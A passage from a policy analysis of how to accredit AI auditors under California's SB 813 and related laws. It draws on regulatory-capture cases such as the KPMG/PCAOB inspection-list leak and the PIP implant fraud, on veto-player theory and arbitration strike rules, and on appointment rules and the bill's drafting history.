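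A developer could also object to a critic directly by arguing that her published warnings show bias or that her organization cannot protect secrets. The accreditor can check the objection about secrets by examining the organization's security. The objection about bias deserves little weight unless the accreditor would also exclude people who have praised the developer.

Signs of capture at this stage appear in the applications. An accreditor can ask how much of an applicant's income came from each developer, who wrote its references, and which developers refused it access. The accreditor could also rely less on past access by giving every applicant the same practical test, such as finding faults planted in a model whose weights anyone can download. An auditor critical of developers could then show competence without needing their permission.

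### Deciding, delaying and shopping around

An interested party that cannot get a rival's application refused may settle for delaying it, since officials have to defend a refusal but can blame a delay on a staff shortage. Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, first sought SEC recognition in 1998 and obtained it at the end of 2007. Its supporters saw a strict outsider kept waiting while agencies paid by bond issuers prospered. In 2013, however, the SEC barred Egan-Jones from some kinds of official rating work for 18 months because it had misstated its experience in a later application. A long wait can mean that officials are protecting incumbents or that they have found a problem with the applicant. Comparing waiting times and officials' questions across many applicants would help distinguish between these explanations.

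A member with ties to a developer may also be able to block an approval, or a governor may appoint members who share a developer's views. Officials may approve a weak applicant because they need its fees. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that one of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the regulator's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator.

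Banks could also choose their regulator by changing their legal form, and Carpenter and Moss describe how some did this to get the least rigorous one. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, the year before it had to sell itself. Each such move was more valuable to the regulator because it depended on fees. This looks more like capture than the rating agency case does, because the companies deliberately sought a weaker supervisor. Proving capture would still require showing that the regulator relaxed its supervision to attract or keep them.

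AI auditors may soon have a similar choice among states. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because developers might face conflicting definitions of good practice, since Ohio was considering its own system of IVOs and Connecticut was starting a pilot. States could reduce that problem by recognizing one another's approvals, but an auditor that California had refused could then get approved in the most lenient state and use that approval in California. To prevent this, each state would need to ask applicants about refusals and withdrawn applications elsewhere, and to keep the right to reject an auditor that another state had approved.

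### Renewal and the leaked inspection list

An accreditor that inspects completed audits before renewing an approval gives the auditor a reason to find out which audits it will choose.

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of US public companies, keeps its choice of audits secret until shortly before an inspection so that firms cannot tidy up their files. In 2014, KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, received about twice as many criticisms from these inspections as its competitors. It started hiring the PCAOB's staff, including Brian Sweet, who joined in 2015. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* recounts his later testimony about his first days at the firm. KPMG executives questioned him about inspection plans over lunch on his first day. On the second, a senior colleague told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth,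 his boss asked for the list of audits to be inspected, and Sweet provided it.

Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board, supplied more lists in 2016 and 2017. In January 2017, after missing a promotion, he passed on a preliminary list and sent his CV to a contact at KPMG, asking for help getting a job there. The Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information* describes how senior KPMG staff arranged secret reviews of the 2016 selections. The reviewers improved the files and in some cases did audit work that nobody had done at the time. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received early warning about her own audit reported it.

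The consequences were severe at first. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) announced proceedings against former PCAOB and KPMG officials. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Bloomberg Tax reported that the firm admitted wrongdoing. David Middendorf, who had run KPMG's department responsible for audit quality, was sentenced that September to a year and a day in prison.

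The criminal convictions did not last. An appeals court had ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information was not "property" under the federal fraud laws. The law firm King & Spalding explains that in December 2023 prosecutors conceded they had not shown that the inspection lists were property. The indictments against Middendorf and Wada were dropped. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, vacating the last in March 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024). A law that creates an AI accreditor should therefore make it a specific offence to leak or use the accreditor's inspection plans.

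The leak is the clearest of these cases. Senior people at a regulated firm deliberately corrupted inspections over several years, and an employee of the regulator helped them while looking for a job with the firm. But the board did not relax its standards for KPMG or know that the results were misleading, so the firm captured part of the inspection process but not the institution. The firm was an auditor, not one of the companies being audited, so an AI accreditor will need to guard its plans from both auditors and the companies they audit.

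Such a scheme can leave evidence even if nobody confesses. An auditor's inspected files may suddenly become much better than the rest of its work, or show edits made long after the audit ended. The accreditor could add a few audits to the sample at the last minute and compare them with those on the original list.

### What the breast-implant scandal shows

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French breast-implant manufacturer, hid its fraud from inspectors without needing a leak, because the inspectors announced their visits. From 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997 and visited regularly, but PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing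 unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in December 2013. Courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. In May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

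PIP paid TÜV Rheinland but also deceived it, and no good evidence has emerged that PIP influenced the authority that designated TÜV Rheinland. On the public record, this was fraud that weak oversight failed to catch. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules alone would be the wrong response, because an entirely independent inspector who announced every visit could also have missed the silicone.

The EU changed both the inspections and the designation process. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing medical-device notified bodies, which made it harder for a lenient authority to approve a weak body on its own. A regulation that took full effect in May 2021 required surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years and made existing notified bodies apply again. Only about 20 had qualified by then, far fewer than under the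 old rules, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. An AI accreditor would have even fewer auditors, so if it made them all reapply at once, it might soon face similar pressure to postpone its rules.

### Removal as a threat

A strict auditor may soften its findings because it fears losing its approval, even if that approval is never revoked. Doubts about objectivity and lapses in cybersecurity are proper grounds for removal under SB 813. But suppose an auditor sends a developer a critical draft on Monday, and on Thursday the developer complains that one of the auditor's staff mishandled a confidential file. Even if the agency eventually dismisses the complaint, the auditor may spend months paying lawyers while other developers avoid hiring it. A rival auditor could use the same tactic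 to win a competitor's clients.

The developer might also threaten to sue the agency if it failed to act. Carpenter and Moss count threats of legal or political retaliation as a mechanism of capture, because such threats can frighten an official who would otherwise serve the public.

The timing of a complaint is the best clue to whether a developer filed it to punish an auditor. An accreditor could record when each complaint arrived and whether the complainant had an unfinished or unpublished audit with that auditor. If complaints cluster around the auditors that report the most faults, either those auditors are careless or developers are punishing them. Repeating a few of their audits would help show which. The accreditor could also make such complaints less of a threat by letting an auditor finish its current work during an investigation, unless there was evidence of immediate danger, such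 as a continuing leak of model weights.

### California's working groups

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the agency's criteria and procedures. The July draft did not specify their members. The enacted text on GovBuddy requires them to include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". The agency need only consult auditors, academics, and labour and consumer groups "as appropriate", so the law guarantees a place in the process to developers' engineers but not to independent evaluators.

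The agency needs the engineers, who know, for example, how a developer stores its training records and which test results are easy to fake. The California Chamber of Commerce fairly objected to the earlier draft that no seven commissioners could have enough expertise to judge AI standards in every industry. A civil servant without technical help would be in a worse position.

But these engineers would be helping to decide who may audit their employers. Choosing engineers from competing companies is a partial safeguard, because each has good reason to object if another proposes a test that favours their own company's models. Rivalry will not produce strong rules where the companies' interests coincide, for example on whether auditors may interview staff without a manager present, or how many weeks an audit should last.

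The safety experts are supposed to supply the opposing view, but SB 813 does not define "safety experts" or require them to be independent of developers. A developer's own head of safety could qualify. It also does not set the balance between the two groups, require members to disclose their shareholdings, or specify who will chair the meetings. The agency could settle all of this itself. It could pay independent experts for their time, and let engineers give evidence on feasibility without helping to choose the entry criteria. If an engineer said some form of access was unsafe, the agency could ask for a demonstration and invite a specialist experienced in secure access to test the claim.

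The working groups only advise, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. This is better than giving companies a vote, but it may make less difference than it seems if the agency lacks the staff to question the advice. The criteria are due by May 2027, so whoever brings a finished draft will have an advantage. Developers can spare engineers to write one more easily than a nonprofit with thirty staff can.

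### Industry support for audit laws

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois audit law, and in June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory independent evaluation and suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators. This support does not show that there was a shift away from the public interest or that either company caused one, though some critics will take it as a sign of capture. Large developers may support an audit law because they hope audits will burden smaller rivals, because they prefer a law they helped to shape to a stricter one later, or because they believe audits would make AI safer.

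AI companies and their trade groups also don't always want the same thing. The Assembly committee recorded TechNet's opposition to SB 813, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Industry support doesn't prove that a law is captured, because by the same reasoning industry opposition would prove that it is sound, and different letters about SB 813 would lead to opposite conclusions.

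The working groups may produce better evidence of capture. Suppose developers' engineers proposed that auditors never see training records, the independent experts showed that auditors could see them safely, and the agency adopted the ban without answering the experts. That decision alone could be a mistake rather than a sign of capture. The case for capture would be strong if the agency also left the experts' objections unanswered on interviews, the length of audits and the choice of IVOs, and the same companies had pressed for each result.

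## What happens when more parties hold a veto?

The company engineers in California's working groups can advise the agency but cannot block its decisions. If several parties could block decisions, a developer trying to capture the process would have to win over all of them to get a bad decision through, but only one to stop a good decision. Whether another veto helps depends largely on what happens when the parties cannot agree.

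In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. A new US law, for example, normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. *Veto Players* (2002), also by Tsebelis, uses the term "winset" for the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, nothing changes. If it contains several changes, the agenda setter, the veto player that can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer, chooses among them.

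A board member whom the others can outvote is not a veto player, though the board as a whole may be. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act gives developers a formal veto over who becomes an IVO. An industry seat on an accreditor's board would give them one if the board had to decide unanimously.

### Setting the criteria

On an invented scale of strictness, 0 means an accreditor admits anyone and 10 means the strictest criteria anybody has proposed. The criteria now stand at 5, the agency wants 7, and a member representing the public wants 9. Each party prefers criteria closer to its own ideal.

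The agency will accept anything between 5 and 9, because all those points are less than 2 away from its ideal. The public member will accept anything above 5, so any proposal between 5 and 9 can pass. If the agency sets the agenda, it will propose 7. If the public member does, it will propose something just under 9, which the agency would still slightly prefer to 5.

Suppose a developers' representative who wants 3 also gets a veto. She will accept only a move to somewhere between 1 and 5, and the other two will accept only a move above 5. The winset is empty, so the criteria stay at 5 even though two of the three want them stricter.

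If the criteria start at 1, all three want to tighten them, but the representative will accept only levels below 5, because 5 is as far from her ideal of 3 as 1 is. If she sets the agenda, she will propose 3.

| Strictness now | What can pass if the agency and public member hold vetoes | What can pass if the developers' representative holds one too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything stricter | Between 1 and 5 |
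| 5 | Between 5 and 9 | Nothing |
| 8 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 | Between 8 and 10 | Between 8 and 10 |

The representative's veto makes no difference in the last two rows, where the criteria are already strict. It matters most near the bottom of the scale, where a new accreditor begins. A legislature might try to balance her veto by giving another to a safety group that wants 10, but this would not change the first two rows, because the group could stop the board from loosening the criteria but could not make it tighten them.

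Counting vetoes can therefore mislead. A second developer that wanted 4 would add no obstacle, because it would accept any change that the first developer and the public member both preferred. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). If the second developer wanted 2 instead, it would not be absorbed, and tightening from 1 would stop short of 3. If every large developer had a veto, the most lenient one would limit how far tightening could go.

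Vetoes can also protect good criteria. Suppose the criteria have reached 8 when a new governor appoints an agency head who wants 2. The agency and the developers' representative would agree on 3, and only the public member's veto would stop them. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether stability is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. A legislature could get most of the protection while making the criteria easier to tighten, by letting a majority tighten them but requiring the public member's consent to loosen them. But established auditors might then push through excessive requirements to keep out rivals, and the public member might refuse to relax them.

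### Admitting an auditor

A decision about one applicant is different because the board can only approve or reject, and honest members may make mistakes. Suppose three reviewers judge each applicant independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time, whether the applicant is fit or unfit. If approval must be unanimous, an unfit auditor is accredited only when all three reviewers are wrong, while under majority rule two wrong votes are enough.

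Now suppose one of the three is replaced with a captured reviewer who always votes for lenient auditors and against strict ones. The table gives each applicant's chance of admission. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI auditors make mistakes.

| Reviewers and applicant | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest reviewers, unfit applicant | 0.2³ = 0.8% | (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4% |
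| Three honest reviewers, fit applicant | 0.8³ = 51.2% | (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ = 89.6% |
| One captured reviewer, unfit and lenient applicant | 0.2² = 4% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |
| One captured reviewer, fit and strict applicant | 0% | 0.8² = 64% |

With honest reviewers, unanimity keeps out almost every unfit auditor but also rejects nearly half of the fit ones, a serious loss in a field with so few specialists. If one reviewer is captured, unanimity rejects every strict auditor, so only lenient ones get in. Majority rule gives a strict auditor a reasonable chance, but an unfit lenient auditor can get in if a single honest reviewer makes a mistake.

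Which of these failures is worse depends on who picks the auditor for each audit. A developer that chooses its own auditor needs only one bad firm on the list to get a lenient audit. If five unfit, lenient firms applied to the board with the captured reviewer, the chance that at least one got in would be about 18% under unanimity and 89% under majority rule. If a third party assigned auditors by lottery, a bad firm would get only its share of the work, and having enough good firms in the draw would matter more. Majority rule therefore works better when auditors are assigned than when developers choose them.

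Adding reviewers helps with both problems. On a five-member board with one captured member and three votes needed to admit, a fit strict auditor has an 82% chance of admission and an unfit lenient one has an 18% chance. But the board would have to find five qualified people in a small field, and people from the same circle tend to make the same mistakes. If the honest reviewers always made the same mistakes, adding more of them would not help.

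Empty seats can create vetoes by accident. Tsebelis points out that under a rule requiring a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The European Parliament needs such a majority to amend some laws, so if half its members stay away, everyone present has to agree. Similarly, if an accreditor's board had five seats, two of them vacant, and needed three votes to grant an approval, each remaining member could block it. Whoever appoints members could create that situation by leaving seats vacant. Requiring a majority of the members in office would avoid this, provided the law also set a minimum number of members.

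### Removing an auditor

A veto can block an auditor's admission, but once admitted, the auditor keeps its approval unless the board acts, so a veto then protects it. If the three-member board needs unanimity to remove an auditor, its captured reviewer can keep a lenient one in place however many bad audits the others find. Under majority rule, the two honest reviewers would have a 64% chance of removing it.

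Easier removal also puts strict auditors at risk. The captured reviewer will vote to remove a fit strict auditor at every opportunity. Under majority rule, the auditor is removed if even one honest colleague mistakenly agrees, which has a 36% chance of happening. If removal required a unanimous vote, the chance would be 4%. A legislature therefore cannot simply make removal as easy as possible.

One remedy is to use different voting rules for admission and removal. Suppose the five-member board with one captured member requires four votes to admit an auditor and three to remove one. An unfit lenient auditor would have about a 3% chance of admission and, if admitted, an 82% chance of removal when its case came to a vote. But a fit strict applicant would have only a 41% chance of admission. Once admitted, it would face an 18% risk of removal at each vote, or about 63% over five separate votes.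 A developer could exploit this by filing repeated complaints, so the board should hold a new removal vote only when it has new evidence, such as a failed repeat of one of the auditor's tests.

The EU's rules for notified bodies already treat admission and removal differently. Any member state can hold up an admission by objecting under Article 30(4) of the AI Act, which Blue Note Logic reproduces. The Commission can withdraw a bad body's designation, so no member state can protect it indefinitely. The arrangement is weaker against a government that objects to a strict foreign body to help a local company.

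Automatic expiry changes what happens if the board does nothing. Tsebelis notes that the proper baseline for a winset is the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. If approvals lapse unless the board renews them, a captured reviewer can no longer save a lenient auditor by blocking action. But if renewal must be unanimous, the same reviewer can end a strict auditor's approval by voting no. Expiry therefore works better with renewal by majority, however long approvals last.

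Criteria can also expire, and then the fallback matters a great deal. If the criteria in the earlier example lapsed to 1, the developers' representative could hold out for something below 5. If they lapsed to a strict set at 10, written in advance by the legislature, she and the agency would both accept 8 to avoid it. The public member would accept anything just above 8. A strict fallback weakens the developers' veto without taking away their seat, but it could leave the country with very few auditors if the board still failed to agree.

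Another option is to give each member one veto per term and decide everything else by majority. Tsebelis mentions a related proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a senate that cannot veto every time. A captured member could then keep out only one of six strict applicants. An honest member could save the veto for something serious, such as an applicant that had mishandled model weights. In a field this small, though, the one rejected applicant might be the only independent specialist in biological risk. The veto should not apply to removals, because a captured member might need to protect only one auditor.

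### Strike lists from arbitration

Arbitration can give each side a limited veto. When investors bring claims against brokers, FINRA sends both sides a randomly generated list of possible arbitrators. Each side can strike some names and then ranks the rest. FINRA combines the rankings and appoints the highest-ranked person available, as its *12403. Cases with Three Arbitrators* provides. A similar rule for disputes within the industry, *13404. Striking and Ranking Arbitrators*, usually lets each side strike up to four names from a list for any reason. Neither side can reject everybody, and a strike affects only that case.

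An accreditor could use strikes to choose the auditor for a particular audit or the reviewers for a particular application. Someone would have to represent the public, because an audit has no natural opposing party like the investor in an arbitration. In the earlier example, the developer had five approved auditors, two of them lenient, and a fresh random draw each year gave it about a 6% chance of three lenient audits in a row. If the developer could strike one strict auditor before each draw, that chance would roughly double to 12.5%. If a public representative could also strike one lenient auditor, the chance would fall to about 4%.

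That calculation assumes that the representative knows which auditors are lenient. In arbitration, consumers often do not know which arbitrators favour the industry. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied roughly 5,000 disputes between consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the random lists than those who tended to favour consumers. Firms had an advantage because they were better at striking unfavourable arbitrators, and some reportedly keep private rankings for this purpose. The advantage shrank when a consumer hired a lawyer who specialized in arbitration.

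Strikes can also change how arbitrators behave, because FINRA pays them only for cases they get. In a model that Egan and colleagues fitted to the data, arbitrators compete to avoid being struck by firms, so the whole pool becomes more favourable to the industry. The model implies that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 40% of that increase comes from removing the bias across the pool, which even a well-informed consumer could not avoid. Allowing more strikes or paying arbitrators more would hurt uninformed consumers. These model estimates are less certain than the selection pattern itself, but auditors who are paid only when chosen would have much the same motive.

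A public representative who handled every audit would know more than an investor with a single claim, especially if she could see the results of repeated tests. Even so, when two well-informed sides strike candidates, they tend to leave somebody in the middle. That is reasonable for a dispute between two parties, but the auditor most acceptable to both sides may not be the one most likely to find a dangerous fault.

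Ranking also makes each side guess which names the other will strike, because a party has no reason to use its own strike on those names. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested this with 158 students, who chose among five options worth different amounts to each player. Only 26% to 50% of choices simply followed the player's true preferences, depending on how far the players' interests conflicted. In 9% to 27% of results, either another option would have been better for both players or one player got something worse than their middle choice.

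A simpler procedure did better in the same experiment. One player named three of the five options, and the other picked from those three. The share of bad results fell to between 1 in 33 and about 1 in 6, although the improvement was not statistically significant in one of the four set-ups. For AI audits, the public representative could name three of five approved auditors and let the developer pick. She could leave out both lenient firms, while the developer could still avoid an auditor that worked closely with a competitor. However, the players in the experiment knew each other's preferences, and a representative who could not recognize a lenient auditor might shortlist one.

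A limit on strikes is also worth little if a party can remove more names by alleging bias. In January 2026, FINRA let the brokerage Stifel remove two potential arbitrators who had previously awarded substantial damages against it in related cases, as Neely, Sherman and Gorga report in *FINRA Grants Removal of Arbitrators Based on Adverse Awards in Related Matters*. PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, objected in *Improper Application of FINRA Rule 12407(a)* (2026) that FINRA was removing arbitrators solely because they had decided earlier cases about the same broker or product. PIABA's members benefit from keeping arbitrators who award large damages, but the same problem could easily arise in AI auditing. If a critical audit counted as evidence of bias, a developer could remove every auditor who had criticized it.

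### How well the theory predicts

Most tests of veto-player theory concern governments and legislatures, and their results are mixed. Tsebelis examined 75 significant labour laws in 15 Western European countries and found that fewer were passed where the veto players' views were further apart. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over roughly 20 years and reports no general support for the theory. Coalitions that needed every member party for a majority passed fewer reforms when the parties' views were further apart, but minority governments and coalitions with more parties than they needed did not.

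This pattern makes sense because a party can block a reform only if the others need its votes. This suggests the theory should work better for an accreditor whose law requires unanimity than for one whose members merely try to reach consensus. Even a legal veto may be weaker than it looks if others can bypass it. Tsebelis recounts that when President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the government's ordinances, the parliamentary majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

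Applying the theory also requires information that is hard to get. Angelova and colleagues inferred the parties' positions from election manifestos and used the average position of governments over the previous four years as a proxy for the status quo. An outsider studying an AI accreditor could look at developers' letters, but a developer that would accept a strictness of 5 has good reason to say it wants 2. Strictness also doesn't always fit on one scale. A developer might welcome tough tests of auditors' technical skill but oppose giving them any right to interview its staff.

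When there are several issues, the parties can trade. Tsebelis leaves most side payments out of his theory because they could make almost any outcome acceptable. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge (2009) studied 48 mostly contested EU proposals. A model based on each government's position on each proposal predicted opposition in about a quarter of cases, but governments cast only 14 No votes out of 719. When König and Junge simulated governments trading support across a few proposals, the predicted level of agreement rose quickly. They did not observe actual trades, so the simulation is only evidence that deals could explain the consensus.

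On an accreditor's board, a developers' representative might accept stricter rules on auditors' qualifications in return for a rule that keeps auditors away from training records. The trade would break the deadlock in the first example, and might leave the public better or worse off. The minutes would record no veto. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, make a similar point about the EU, where the Council and Parliament have rarely vetoed the Commission's secondary legislation, but their power to do so may still have influenced it. The number of times a developers' representative had blocked something would therefore be a poor measure of her influence.

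## Who should appoint and remove the accreditors?

A developer that wants a lenient board can try to win over its members individually or lobby whoever appoints them. Lobbying the appointer is often easier, because a single governor or cabinet secretary may fill most of the seats. It works best when many seats fall vacant at once and nobody else has to approve the choices. An appointer who can dismiss members at will keeps some influence over them after they take office.

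### How far one new member can move a board

When a board decides by majority vote along a single scale, it usually adopts the median member's preference. Suppose the five members of an accreditor's board want criteria at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on the earlier scale, where 10 is strictest. The board will settle on 5, because the members at 5, 7 and 9 would vote down anything more lenient and those at 2, 4 and 5 would vote down anything stricter.

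Now suppose the strictest member, at 9, leaves, and a governor who is friendly to developers appoints somebody who wants 0, the most lenient position possible. The members then stand at 0, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the median, which sets the criteria, falls only from 5 to 4. An appointee who wanted 3 would have had the same effect.

If the middle two of the four remaining members are at *a* and *b*, and a newcomer joins at *x*, the new median is the middle value of *a*, *b* and *x*, so it always lies within the range from *a* to *b*.

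| Member who leaves | Members who remain | Where the new median can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 5 to 7 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 4 to 7 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4 to 5 |
| 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4 to 5 |

Developers should therefore care most about who replaces the median member. Replacing the member at 2 with somebody at 0 would change nothing.

This protection weakens quickly when seats become vacant at the same time. If the members at 7 and 9 left and the governor replaced them with people at 0, the median would drop from 5 to 2. With three like-minded appointees, the governor could put the median anywhere, whatever the other two members thought.

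The result also depends on majority voting. If the board had to be unanimous, one new member at 0 could block any tightening. The result further assumes that members have equal influence and fixed opinions, but a chair who controls the agenda and the staff can have much more influence than her one vote gives her.

### Confirmation as a bargain

Moraski and Shipan (1999), in *The Politics of Supreme Court Nominations*, added the US Senate to this account. The president wants to move the Court's median towards his own view, and the Senate confirms a nominee only if it prefers the resulting Court to the one that would follow a rejection. The president's freedom to choose a nominee therefore depends on the Senate's views.

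Suppose the member at 5 has left the accreditor's board, and the remaining members are at 2, 4, 7 and 9. The criteria stay at 5 while the seat is empty, because the two lenient members and the two strict ones block each other. The governor wants the criteria at 1, and a state senate must confirm the governor's nominee.

| What the senate wants | New medians it will accept | The governor's best result |
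|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 4, the lowest the remaining members allow |
| 4.75 | 4.5 to 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5 to 7 | 5, so nothing changes |

A senate that wants 3 would not stop the governor from nominating even somebody at 0. Confirmation protects the criteria only when the senate disagrees with the governor. Moraski and Shipan found that presidents took the Senate's position into account when they chose justices.

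Snyder and Weingast (2000), in *The American System of Shared Powers*, applied similar reasoning to the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, and found that the president and the Senate both shaped its membership. The board is a closer comparison for an AI accreditor than the Supreme Court is, because its members serve limited terms and regularly decide cases that matter to particular industries.

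Employers and unions, however, both have money, lawyers and allies in the Senate, so each can resist a nominee who favours the other. Safety groups have far less money than AI developers. If the governor refused to drop a strict nominee, a confirmation vote could give developers a second chance to block the appointment, while safety groups could lack the influence to block a lenient nominee.

### Balancing a board by party

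Many US agencies have a partisan-balance rule, which typically allows no more than three of five members to come from the same party. In *Partisan Balance with Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) studied more than 500 appointees to 23 agencies over six presidencies and found that these rules do constrain presidents, and more so in recent decades. Sceptics had long suspected that presidents could get round the rules by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. That has become harder because liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats are now rare, so a president who must appoint somebody from the other party usually gets somebody who disagrees with him.

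The rule works because party is a good predictor of a member's views on the agency's business, but it may be a poor one in AI auditing. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026), and a politician of either party might want to protect a developer based in her state. A board with three Democrats and two Republicans could still agree unanimously on lenient criteria.

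Limiting members' ties to the industry would address the problem more directly. The law that created the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, requires exactly two of the board's five members to be current or former certified public accountants. This guarantees some knowledge of the work but denies the profession a majority. An AI accreditor could similarly reserve two seats for people who have worked for developers or auditors, and bar them from the rest.

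### California's abandoned commission

SB 813 went through four arrangements in about sixteen months. CalMatters keeps the successive versions of the bill, which show how many of the decision-makers the governor would have chosen.

| Version | Who would decide | Chosen by the governor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The attorney general | None |
| 5 January 2026 | Commission of eight | Six, plus an official who already worked for the governor |
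| 16 June 2026 | Commission of seven, with an agency designating IVOs | Five |
| 2 July 2026 | The same | Four |
| 24 August 2026, and the enacted law | Government Operations Agency | The agency's secretary |

Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so the 2025 version of the bill gave the governor no direct control. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve verifiers. A coalition of consumer and technology groups pointed out that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to designate at least one organization, even if no applicant was good enough.

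According to a Senate floor analysis, the January draft would have had a new commission designate IVOs. The governor would have chosen six of its eight members. The other two would have been the Director of Emergency Services, whom the governor also appoints, and the attorney general, who would have been the only member independent of the governor. With eight members, the commission could also have deadlocked four to four.

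But the January draft protected commissioners after their appointment. The governor could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not work for an AI developer or deployer during their term, or own shares in an AI company except through a fund. A governor with great power to choose commissioners would have had much less power to punish them for an unwelcome decision.

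The June draft removed all of these protections without replacing them. It also reserved two of the governor's five seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The January version had barred people with such jobs from serving. The press release announcing the new draft, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, described the commission as "AI industry experts, academics, and public officials" and did not mention the seats for civil society and workers.

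The Chamber and TechNet had complained in 2025 that the proposed verification organizations would exclude industry, and the June draft instead gave industry seats on the commission. This reversal is notable, but it does not prove that developers captured the bill. Both groups still objected to the June draft, which also limited the business members' power. The commission would only have written the criteria, and the Business and Consumer Services Agency, under a secretary chosen by the governor, would have decided which auditors met them.

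Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, then asked legislators to give themselves "a meaningful share" of the appointments, so that no branch of government had undue influence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The Speaker would choose the civil society member, and the Rules Committee would choose the workers' representative.

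The same amendments took two appointments from the governor but added one, because the governor would have chosen the practising accountant who replaced the accountancy board's president. The governor would still have appointed four of the seven members, a majority. An August analysis for the Assembly Appropriations Committee says five, but the bill's text lists only four.

The accountant's seat could have mattered more than the Legislature's two seats combined. Suppose the governor's appointees all want criteria at 3, the accountancy board's president wants 5, and the attorney general and the members for workers and civil society want 6, 7 and 8 unless the governor appoints them. The median is 3 whether the governor makes five appointments, as in the June draft, or four, as in the July draft. If legislators had made their two appointments and kept the accountancy board's president, the seven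 members would have wanted 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the median would have been 5.

Real appointees would not agree so consistently, especially since the reserved seats would have required even a governor who wanted strict audits to appoint two people from AI businesses. Sharing appointments among offices also adds little political variety when one party holds them all. Democrats control both the governorship and the Legislature, so their appointees might not have differed much.

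The June and July drafts also did not stagger the commissioners' renewable four-year terms. All the appointed members would have started by July 2027 and finished at about the same time. One new member can move the commission's median only so far, but that limit would have given no protection when the whole commission came up for replacement.

### Why California dropped the commission

Legislators removed the commission late, in the amendments of 24 August. The bill had passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 13 August with an amendment to remove "contingency language", which had tied the bill's operation to other bills (*Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026*, 2026). The official summary of the 24 August amendments gives no reason for them and says only that they recast the responsibilities of the agency and the IVOs.

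Several earlier objections may explain the change, though the record does not show which of them persuaded legislators. The Appropriations analysis estimated that the commission and its staff would cost the state an unknown amount, probably tens of millions of dollars a year. They would have belonged to an agency that opened only on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Technology warned that their work would overlap with its own duties under an existing AI law and might produce conflicting recommendations. In response to the Chamber's doubts about the commissioners' expertise, the privacy committee's analysis suggested making the commission more fully part of the agency.

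The commission might never have met, because the July draft of SB 813 would have transferred its work to an "e-Safety Advisory Commission" if a separate bill, AB 1709, created one. Newsom signed AB 1709 on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). That law mainly concerns addictive features on platforms used by children under 16. Had the July text passed unchanged, a commission created by that law would have written the criteria for AI auditors, and the argument over seats on the original commission would not have mattered.

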